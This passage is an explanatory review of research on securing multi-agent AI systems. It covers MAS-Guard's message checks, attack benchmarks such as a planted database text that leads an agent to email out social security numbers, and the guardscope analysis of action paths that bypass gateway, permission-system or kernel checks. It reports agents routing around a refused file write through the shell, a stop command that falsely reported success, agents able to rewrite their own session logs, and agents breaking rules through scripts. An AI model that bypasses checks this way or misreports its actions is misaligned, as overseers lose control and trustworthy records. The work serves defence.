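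The same method works for an agent that the shop can see only from outside, such as one run by the courier company. The shop can write a role for it and check the task it receives and the report it returns. Kachuee and colleagues acknowledge that such checks cannot detect or undo what happens inside the agent.

### Four responses to a violation

MAS-Guard can respond to a message or action in four ways:

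- **Allow:** it goes ahead.
- **Reflect:** the agent gets feedback and can correct itself.
- **Confirm:** it waits for the user's approval.
- **Block:** it does not go ahead.

If checks disagree, MAS-Guard applies the strictest response. If the checks on a message take longer than a time limit, set to 45 seconds in the tests, MAS-Guard cancels the unfinished ones and lets the message through. Claude Code instead blocks a tool call when its checks time out.

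No users took part in the experiments, so MAS-Guard blocked every action that needed confirmation. Claude Code's users approved 93% of requests for confirmation, so in practice this check would probably stop fewer attacks and interrupt fewer harmless tasks.

### Attacks on three models from 2026

Four of the six benchmarks involve several agents. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) attacks existing multi-agent systems through an agent's inputs, role description or messages. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) adds agents that collude or deliberately contradict each other. As used here, the privacy benchmark AgentLeak counts leaks in final answers, messages, tool calls and tool results.

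The fourth benchmark comes from *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026). An attacker plants text in a public database table. When a database agent reads the text, it fetches employees' social security numbers from a private table and gets the orchestrator to have another agent email them out. Kachuee and colleagues rebuilt this benchmark with new attacks because they had no access to the original code or data.

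The other two benchmarks test single agents. In Agent Security Bench (ASB), an attack succeeds if the agent runs a malicious tool. *OverThink* (2025) plants puzzles in retrieved text so that a model spends far more computation on a question, usually without changing its answer. Here an attack succeeds if the model uses at least twice as many reasoning tokens as normal, and at least 256 more.

The table shows attack success rates without any guard and with MAS-Guard.

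| Benchmark (attack cases) | GPT-5.6-Terra | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena (1,000) | 24.0% → 11.0% | 40.0% → 7.9% | 58.1% → 26.6% |
| AgentLeak (666) | 23.1% → 5.0% | 24.9% → 3.8% | 42.8% → 17.0% |
| TAMAS (355) | 7.6% → 2.5% | 15.2% → 5.6% | 33.2% → 8.5% |
| OMNI-LEAK, rebuilt (1,000) | 0.1% → 0.0% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 16.3% → 0.1% |
| ASB (1,270) | 44.6% → 13.2% | 43.4% → 11.9% | 70.8% → 13.8% |
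| OverThink (2,324) | 34.5% → 0.0% | 36.6% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| All six (6,615) | 27.1% → 4.8% | 30.6% → 4.2% | 30.9% → 8.8% |

Attacks between agents are still a problem for newer models. The choice of model can also matter more than whether it has a guard. On ACIArena, Grok-4.3 with MAS-Guard did slightly worse than GPT-5.6-Terra without it.

MAS-Guard slightly reduced the average score on harmless tasks, from 50.0% to 48.4% for GPT-5.6-Terra and by about half a point for the other two models. All three scores stayed within the margin of error of the unguarded ones, which was the standard Kachuee and colleagues had set. But the unguarded agents already failed at many of these tasks. GPT-5.6-Terra's agents made only 19% of the tool calls they needed on TAMAS and completed about 22% of the tasks on AgentLeak. Because the agents had few successes to lose on these tasks, the small drop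 is weak evidence that MAS-Guard wouldn't disrupt a chain that works well. The OverThink questions are a better test because the agents answered most of them correctly without the guard, and accuracy there fell only from 81.3% to 80.7%.

### What each layer contributed

For the removal test, Kachuee and colleagues switched the local checks, fixed rules and content checks on and off in every combination, using GPT-5.6-Terra. The fixed rules cover routes, formats and capabilities, and the content checks cover message topics. The first column of results gives the paper's overall attack success rates. The other two columns split these rates by benchmark type, weighted by number of attack cases.

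| Checks switched on | All six benchmarks | Two single-agent | Four multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 38.1% | 14.0% |
| Local only | 7.8% | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| Fixed rules only | 26.4% | 37.4% | 13.3% |
| Content only | 21.7% | 35.3% | 5.5% |
| Local and fixed rules | 7.7% | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| Local and content | 5.1% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and content | 22.0% | 36.2% | 5.1% |
| All | 4.8% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

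Overall, local checks alone remove most of the successful attacks, and content checks alone remove only about a fifth. But 54% of the attack cases (3,594 of 6,615) come from ASB and OverThink, which have no messages between agents. Kachuee and colleagues did not install the content checks on OverThink, so the 34.6% success rate there with "content only" is a second measurement of an unprotected agent. Those OverThink attacks make up more than half of the successful attacks in the "content only" row.

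For the four multi-agent benchmarks, the rate with content checks alone is:

(1,000 × 12.0% + 666 × 5.7% + 355 × 2.0% + 1,000 × 0.1%) ÷ 3,021 ≈ 5.5%

Content checks therefore removed about 60% of the successful attacks on these benchmarks, and local checks removed about 22%. The result is similar if each of the four benchmarks counts equally, with attacks succeeding 13.7% of the time without checks, 10.0% with local checks and 5.0% with content checks. Content checks did better than local checks on ACIArena, AgentLeak and TAMAS. On the rebuilt OMNI-LEAK, GPT-5.6-Terra resisted almost every attack without any checks, so those thousand cases can't show how well either layer works.

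The largest difference was on ACIArena, where local checks left the rate almost unchanged at 23.8% and content checks halved it to 12.0%. MAS-Guard's local checks examine user input, tool results and tool calls, but not what an agent writes. If the attacker has changed an agent's role description, that agent's harmful message may pass through the chain without triggering any of them.

In one TAMAS case, someone claiming to be the director of e-learning turned a request for one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. The local checks allowed it, but the content check blocked it because the request went beyond what the agent was authorised to do. In an AgentLeak case, an assistant sent a reviewer an ordinary draft letter that also contained a social security number, and again only the content check flagged it.

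Adding local checks to content checks lowered the multi-agent rate only from 5.5% to 5.2%, a difference of about nine cases, which may be due to chance. Local checks can still be useful in a chain because each agent can read a hostile web page, and on ASB they reduced attack success from 44.6% to 15.0%. The four multi-agent benchmarks contain many attacks that begin inside the chain, and a shop whose main risk is a courier's note might face a different mix of attacks.

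The fixed rules made little difference anywhere, mainly because most of these attacks use permitted routes, valid formats and available tools. This isn't evidence against a fixed rule such as a refund limit, because none of MAS-Guard's rules compares an amount with a price.

Using the fixed rules and content checks alone comes close to testing a chain in which the builder cannot look inside any agent. With only these checks, the multi-agent rate was 5.1%, almost the same as with all the checks. This is encouraging for companies that use other firms' agents, but it is a little optimistic because, in some benchmarks, the message layer also checked traffic between agents and their tools, which an outside agent would hide.

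That wider coverage also makes the comparison less precise. MAS-Guard treats the user's request and the final answer as messages too, so its content checks can act at the entry and the exit as well as between agents. The published rates don't show results for each place separately. Kachuee and colleagues also give no usefulness scores for the individual layers, so we don't know how much the content checks alone reduce usefulness. They describe a harmless AgentLeak task in which the content check blocked a request for a document, although it contained only permitted fields.

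### The information behind the content checks

The two layers also differed in how much benchmark-specific information they used. The local checks used general prompts that Kachuee and colleagues had developed on other benchmarks, whereas a programming agent running on GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the roles for each benchmark from its documentation and sample cases. The researchers finalized the roles before running the test cases, which were different from the sample cases.

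This is reasonable, since a company would also write roles from knowledge of its own system, but some of the roles nearly listed the attacks. For ACIArena, the forbidden topics included the benchmark's invented private identity, reports to outside addresses, needless refusals and altered answers, which are the attackers' goals. For AgentLeak, software filled in the allowed and forbidden fields for every case from the benchmark's own data. AgentLeak's interceptor had the same advantage when it reduced internal leaks to 2.4%.

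Results for a simple reminder suggest how much this information helped. In the "sandwich" defence, software follows the text an agent receives with a reminder to stick to its task. Kachuee and colleagues' version named several of the same goals, including private data leaks, outside reporting and artificial refusals. With GPT-5.6-Terra, it lowered attack success on ACIArena from 24.0% to 14.9% without blocking anything. That was about three-quarters of the reduction from content checks. On AgentLeak, where the reminder couldn't list each case's forbidden fields, it made no difference.

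What a check looks for also matters when its position stays nearly the same. An and colleagues built ACI-Sentinel, a filter that removes from an agent's output anything the task doesn't need. In their tests on programming tasks with older models, it reduced the rate at which MetaGPT was hijacked from 79% to zero. Kachuee and colleagues' version, tested on GPT-5.6-Terra, lowered the attack success rate on ACIArena only from 24.0% to 22.5%.

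In one case, a compromised agent wrote a correct program but put a private person's name in a copyright comment. ACI-Sentinel reduced the message to the code, which included the comment, so the comment stayed. MAS-Guard blocked the message because the agent's role prohibited disclosing the name.

This may also explain why message checks worked here after Paul and Nandy's content filter and ChannelGuard's later filters had failed. ChannelGuard compared text with known attack phrases, whereas MAS-Guard compares it with the sender's job. The experiments used different attacks and models, so this is only a likely explanation. Testing it would require giving the local checks the same written roles or giving the message checks only the general prompts, and the removal test did neither.

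### Rival defences and their costs

Kachuee and colleagues compared MAS-Guard with eight other defences. The table shows four of them on GPT-5.6-Terra, with the multi-agent figures recalculated as before.

| Defence | Attack success, all six | Harmless-task score, all six | Attack success, multi-agent | Harmless-task score, multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 50.0% | 14.0% | 42% |
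| MAS-Guard | 4.8% | 48.4% | 5.0% | 41% |
| ToolSafe | 10.6% | 40.5% | 10.6% | 33% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 19.1% | 37.7% | 11.9% | 27% |
| LlamaFirewall | 22.1% | 48.5% | 12.9% | 41% |
| FIDES | 8.2% | 43.3% | 1.4% | 40% |

ToolSafe and AgentDoG 1.5 stopped more attacks than MAS-Guard on ASB, where the harm is a malicious tool call, but also blocked a lot of legitimate work. In one harmless case, a user asked for a list of departments and authorised the system to email it to the internal audit team. AgentDoG 1.5 allowed the database query but blocked the message carrying the result to the next agent. The email still went out, saying the data were unavailable.

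The way Kachuee and colleagues ran these two guards may have further reduced the completion of harmless tasks. The guard in *AgentDoG 1.5* ran only before the final reply, but here it also judged tool calls, which gave it more chances to block something harmless. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) designed the check in *ToolSafe* to give the agent feedback so that it could choose a safer action. In their own tests with prompt injection, this raised the completion of harmless tasks by about 10%. Kachuee and colleagues mostly used ToolSafe to block actions outright. In one ASB case, it stopped a malicious tool, but the agent never returned to its research task.

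LlamaFirewall combines a prompt injection detector with checks on the agent's reasoning and on code. It barely affected harmless tasks. Most of its benefit came on ASB, and on ACIArena it lowered attack success only from 24.0% to 22.7%. An and colleagues had already found that injection detectors do poorly against attacks between agents, because a compromised agent's messages can look like normal ones.

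#### Keeping outside data away from the planner

FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), limits which data can influence a decision and does not try to recognise attacks. It labels every piece of data by how far the system can trust it. Software stores untrusted data out of sight and gives the model that plans the next step (the planner) only a placeholder. A second model, which has no tools, can read the hidden data and answer questions about it. When the planner proposes an action, software checks the labels on the decision and its arguments against a policy.

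In the shop, the courier's note would stay hidden from the planner, which might see only a "yes" to the question "Is the parcel lost?" If the payment tool's policy required a trusted amount and account, software would refuse the £900 payment. A false report of a loss could still get through if the policy accepted yes-or-no answers from untrusted data.

On the four multi-agent benchmarks, FIDES did better than MAS-Guard, with a 1.4% attack success rate and almost the same score on harmless tasks. Kachuee and colleagues focus on the overall figures, where FIDES does worse than MAS-Guard on both measures. Most of its drop in usefulness came from the OverThink questions, on which accuracy fell from 81.3% to 49.1%. The agent has to answer those questions from a retrieved document, which FIDES hides from the planner.

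FIDES was weakest on ASB, where attacks still succeeded 39.3% of the time. Many of these attacks arrive in the user's request, which FIDES treats as trusted by design. The trade-off for its good result on multi-agent tasks was also larger with Grok-4.3. With that model, FIDES had a multi-agent attack rate of 4.0%, compared with 13.6% for MAS-Guard, but its score on harmless tasks was about nine points lower.

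Kachuee and colleagues describe only the part of FIDES that hides data, not its policy check on tool calls. Costa and colleagues found that this check was essential for security. In their benchmark tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES without the policy check, and none with the check switched on. The check also lowered the share of tasks completed by 4.5 to 16 percentage points across the four areas they tested.

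Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, recovered some of that loss by telling the planner about the labels and policies, so it could avoid plans the software would reject. Without human help, their agent completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES. It can also ask a person to approve a piece of data once, instead of each action based on it. If a trusted colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email and the agent does all ten.

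### Attackers and failures outside the test

MAS-Guard assumes that the software carrying the messages is sound and that MAS-Guard can intercept every message. If an attacker takes over that software or finds a connection that bypasses it, the harmful text may never reach the message layer. MAS-Guard does not make the same assumption about the orchestrator agent, whose messages it checks. The roles also have to be written carefully, because a role that is too loose lets attacks through and one that is too strict stops legitimate work.

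Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on fixed sets of attacks and report no trial in which an attacker studied it and adapted. ChannelGuard gave no protection once attackers knew its list of phrases. Rewording may help an attacker less against a written role, because the role forbids the goal as well as particular words. A request for £900 is still a request for payment however the order agent words it. But a model still has to recognise it as one, and the attacker may find an attack that the role permits, such as sending a false delivery status.

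Kachuee and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the guard's feedback to improve an attack step by step. The reflect response gives such feedback, though to the agent and not directly to the attacker. Because of this risk, the team has kept the exact prompts of the local checks private. It is considering controlled access for researchers, who would probably need it to test the guard independently against adaptive attackers.

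## guardscope: actions that pass no check

MAS-Guard can judge only the messages it can intercept, and every other check in a chain is limited in the same way. Even a perfect refund rule on the shop's payment tool can't stop refunds that the refund agent makes by reaching the payment system from a shell. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, asked which of an agent's actions go through any check. They listed the paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, worked out which check placements cover each path, and tested part of the result on real products.

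### Fifteen paths from decision to effect

In an agent program such as Claude Code, a dispatcher receives the model's tool calls and starts the matching tools. A check on actions can sit in a gateway, a separate server that passes requests from the agent program to its tools. It can also sit inside the agent program, either in its permission system or in a policy engine that applies written rules to each call. Hooks in orchestration frameworks run in much the same position. Finally, the check can sit in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program has to go through to open a file, start another program or use the network.

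The table shows which of three placements would check each path. "Depends" means the answer varies with how the builder has set up the system.

| Path | Example | Plain gateway | Permission system | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function in memory | A tool adds up three prices | No | Yes | No |
| Direct operation | The agent program writes a file itself | No | No | Yes |
| Command | The agent runs a script and waits for it | No | Yes | Yes |
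| Direct network connection | A script uploads a file to a website | No | No | Yes |
| Local go-between | Code sends data to a helper service on the same machine | No | No | Yes |
| Remote tool server | The agent looks up an order on another machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local tool server, over pipes | The same lookup runs as a child program | No | Yes | Yes |
| Local tool server, over a socket | The same lookup uses another local connection | No | Yes | Yes |
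| Tool inside a tool | A refund tool calls a payment server | Depends | No | Yes |
| Delegation | The orchestrator gives a task to a subagent | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Scheduled job | The agent adds a job that runs at night | No | No | Depends |
| Background process | A program keeps running after its tool call ends | No | No | Yes |
| Output without a tool call | Software turns the model's text straight into file changes | No | No | Yes |
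| Other request to a tool server | The agent program fetches a document without calling a tool | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server | The server asks the agent program to run its model | No | No | Yes |

A plain gateway checks one path, the permission system checks five, and a check in the kernel could cover 13. The gateway covers only calls to remote tool servers because no other traffic goes through it. The permission system covers what the dispatcher starts, so it misses anything that happens later without a new tool call. For example, the check on a command covers a script that the agent runs and waits for, but if the script keeps running after the command returns, nothing above the kernel checks what it does next.

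### Why a second check may not add coverage

Toyoda and colleagues compared seven placements that include a check:

| Placement | Paths checked | Paths that depend on the set-up | What the check receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gateway | 1 | 3 | The full request to the tool |
| Gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | 4 | The full request |
| The same, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway | 3 | 4 | The full request |
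| Permission system | 5 | 1 | Tool name, arguments and session context |
| Permission system and gateway | 5 | 1 | All of the above |
| Policy engine | 5 | 1 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | 1 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

Five paths escape every check placed above the kernel: direct operations, local go-betweens, scheduled jobs, background processes and requests from a tool server. Adding a gateway to a permission system still leaves only five other paths checked, because the permission system already covers the gateway's one path. The researchers conclude that combining placements above the kernel gives the checks more information but doesn't let them cover more paths.

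This is right about those five paths but a little too strong overall. Blocking direct network connections also stops uploads that a permission system alone would miss. A gateway can catch a payment call that one tool makes from inside another if the outer tool sends the call through the gateway. The paper lists this path as "depends" for a gateway alone but as always missed when the builder adds a permission system. The second entry is probably wrong, because adding a permission system can't make the gateway miss anything.

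The number of paths that escape the permission system also varies between agent programs. The paper gives Claude Code's built-in file tools as an example of direct operations, which supposedly escape it. But *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code in its default mode asks for approval before its file tool writes outside the project folder.

Their experiments do support the more general point, because they found checks that covered one tool but not another with the same effect. In Google's Gemini CLI, the file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even in the mode that skips approvals, but a shell command could write there. In all five runs with a real model and no attacker, the agent wrote the file through the shell, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had refused.

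A sandbox avoids this problem by limiting everything the agent starts. OpenAI says the sandbox in its programming agent Codex applies to commands such as package managers and test runners, and to the built-in file tools. The sandbox controls which files and networks they can reach, but it doesn't compare the amount of a payment with the price of a kettle.

### Checks that a subagent may not inherit

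Delegation is listed as "depends" for every placement above the kernel. The orchestrator's checks cover a subagent only if the subagent uses the same dispatcher or inherits the checks. A gateway covers a subagent's tool calls only if they go through it too.

Products differ in whether subagents inherit the parent's checks. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, subagents in Codex inherit the current sandbox policy. If a subagent needs a new approval and the run has no way to request it, the action fails and the orchestrator gets the error. Claude Code's built-in subagents also inherit the parent's permission rules. LangChain's Deep Agents library, however, does not pass the main agent's custom middleware to isolated subagents, so a refund limit attached only to the orchestrator would not cover the subagent that pays the refund.

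LangChain's *permissions* explains that, in the same library, any file rules a developer gives a subagent replace the parent's rules. Adding one restriction can therefore remove several others, as it can with Microsoft Foundry's agent guardrails.

A developer has to find out which dispatcher each subagent uses and which checks it inherits, then attach the missing ones. One way to test this is to give the orchestrator a rule against some harmless action and have each subagent attempt that action. Toyoda and colleagues did something similar, starting each measurement only after the check had refused an action that its policy prohibited.

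Inheritance can also leave a subagent with more authority than it needs. Li and colleagues found that in all 45 runs, a subagent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a better arrangement, a system that enforces rules in the kernel. A subagent's process inherits all its parent's rules and can add stricter ones, but cannot remove or weaken any. This works best if each agent has its own process. If the shop's three agents share one, rules based on processes cannot give the order agent less authority than the refund agent.

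Stopping an orchestrator doesn't necessarily stop everything it started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists a separate risk for subagents that keep running after their supervisor has ended. Li and colleagues found a related fault in Claude Code, whose stop command reported success in all five runs while the background process kept going. Codex stopped its process correctly, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. So when a whole-run check ends a suspicious run, the software also has to find and end the processes the run started.

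Toyoda and colleagues assume a single agent and did not test delegation. They argue that a builder can put a check on every agent, and that agents interact over network interfaces, which the list of paths already covers. But agents in one program can pass messages in memory. The kernel would then record only what the subagent does after receiving the message, although the table lists delegation as covered. In the shop, no kernel check would examine the order agent's report that £900 is due. Checks on the content of such messages were the most effective layer in MAS-Guard's multi-agent tests.

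### Full requests at the gateway, system calls at the kernel

The kernel covers so many paths because almost every effect outside a program's own memory involves the operating system, which is particularly useful for scripts. Zheng and colleagues created 190 recordings of coding work based on 38 project rules, such as running the tests before committing a change. In 114 of them, the agent broke the rule directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations. Three defences that check tool calls detected 34 to 40%, and almost none of those hidden in harmless-looking files.

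The comparison somewhat favours ActPlane, because the researchers chose only rules that the kernel can enforce. ActPlane wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 recordings that obeyed the rules, nearly always because an AI-written version of a rule was too broad. The other three defences wrongly intervened in 24 to 28 of those recordings.

Whole-run checks can have the same gaps if they rely on the agent program's own log. *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes that such logs may omit what scripts and child programs do. The agent may also be able to change the log. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex could rewrite their own session records in the mode that skips approvals. A kernel record outside the agent's control would help with both problems.

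But a kernel record contains little about the purpose of an action. If an agent reads a file through a tool server, a gateway receives the whole request, including the tool's name and arguments. The kernel record shows only that a certain process opened a certain file. It also includes activity from unrelated programs on the same machine. *AgentSight* (2025) gives the example of an agent asked to fix a bug in a login module. The fix may involve many file reads, compiler runs and tests, and someone with only the kernel record can't easily tell which of them serve the request.

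A gateway receives the amount and the account for the shop's payment, so it can apply the refund limit if it also has the order price. A kernel check would detect only a connection to the payment company's server. It could restrict that connection to the payment tool's process, which would block payments made through the shell, but another check would have to compare the £900 refund with the £40 order price.

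Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 361 workplace and personal tasks. It stopped 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that occurred without it. The outcomes it missed included changes to a database inside another service.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) is designed to give a low-level check more context. It intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, before they take effect. Fixed rules decide the common cases, and a model judges the rest using the user's task and the tool call. The system stores the model's decisions and reuses them for repeated requests. It can block one harmful operation in a script and let the others continue.

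### Fifteen actions on real products

Toyoda and colleagues tested all the placements with the same 15 actions. Software replayed the actions through a real agent program called Pi, and also through OpenClaw for the plain gateway. No model ran during the tests. A kernel sensor called Tracee independently recorded what happened on the machine, and the researchers compared its record with each product's log of decisions. They counted an action as bypassed if it took effect without a decision.

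Seven of the actions were tool calls. The other eight were direct network connections, new processes, file writes and attempts to read credentials.

| Placement | Product | Tool calls checked (of 7) | Other actions checked (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gateway | Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit | Only those to remote servers | 0 |
| Gateway, with direct connections blocked | The same toolkit | Only those to remote servers | 0, but 2 blocked |
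| The same, with local tool servers routed through it | The same toolkit | 7 | 0, but 2 blocked |
| Permission system, with or without a gateway | Pi's own, and the same toolkit as gateway | 7 | 0 |
| Policy engine | Pi's own | 7 | 0 |
| Kernel | ActPlane | 0 | 7 |

The plain gateway gave the same results with OpenClaw as with Pi, which suggests that where a check is placed matters more than which agent program is used, at least for these actions.

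ActPlane missed eight actions: all seven tool calls and one network message. The researchers say their tests confirmed the expected coverage, but they had expected the kernel position to cover calls to both remote and local tool servers, and ActPlane checked none of them. They explain that a kernel product covers only the operations it has hooks for, so 13 paths is the most that a product in that position can cover. A builder would need to test a current product before relying on it for that coverage. ActPlane also failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions they tried.

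ActPlane and the agent program's own checks covered almost exactly opposite actions. If they worked together as they did separately, they would check:

7 tool calls + 7 other actions = 14 of 15 actions

Blocking direct network connections would stop the remaining one. Nobody tested this combination, but the result supports the researchers' advice to pair checks inside the agent program with monitoring in the kernel.

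The 15 actions represent only four of the 15 paths: direct operations, direct network connections, calls to remote tool servers, and calls to local tool servers over pipes. The researchers assessed coverage of the other 11, including delegation, scheduled jobs and background processes, by analysis. They drew up the list of paths in discussions with two AI models, and real systems may have paths that aren't on it. Replaying fixed actions also can't show how often an agent would take an unchecked path on its own, though the Gemini CLI runs suggest that an agent can do so after an ordinary refusal.

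An action counts as checked even if the policy is badly written and allows everything. By that measure, ChannelGuard's entry filter checked the reworded injections it failed to stop. ActPlane correctly stopped one action in the kernel test, but one denial is weak evidence of how well it would stop real attacks.

A builder can still ask a vendor to list the paths its product covers. *Metis* (2026) argues that such a list is necessary because tools with different checks can often produce the same effect. The builder can also remove unchecked paths. If only the payment tool's server holds the payment key, and that server enforces the refund limit, the refund agent can't get around the limit by calling the payment system from a shell.
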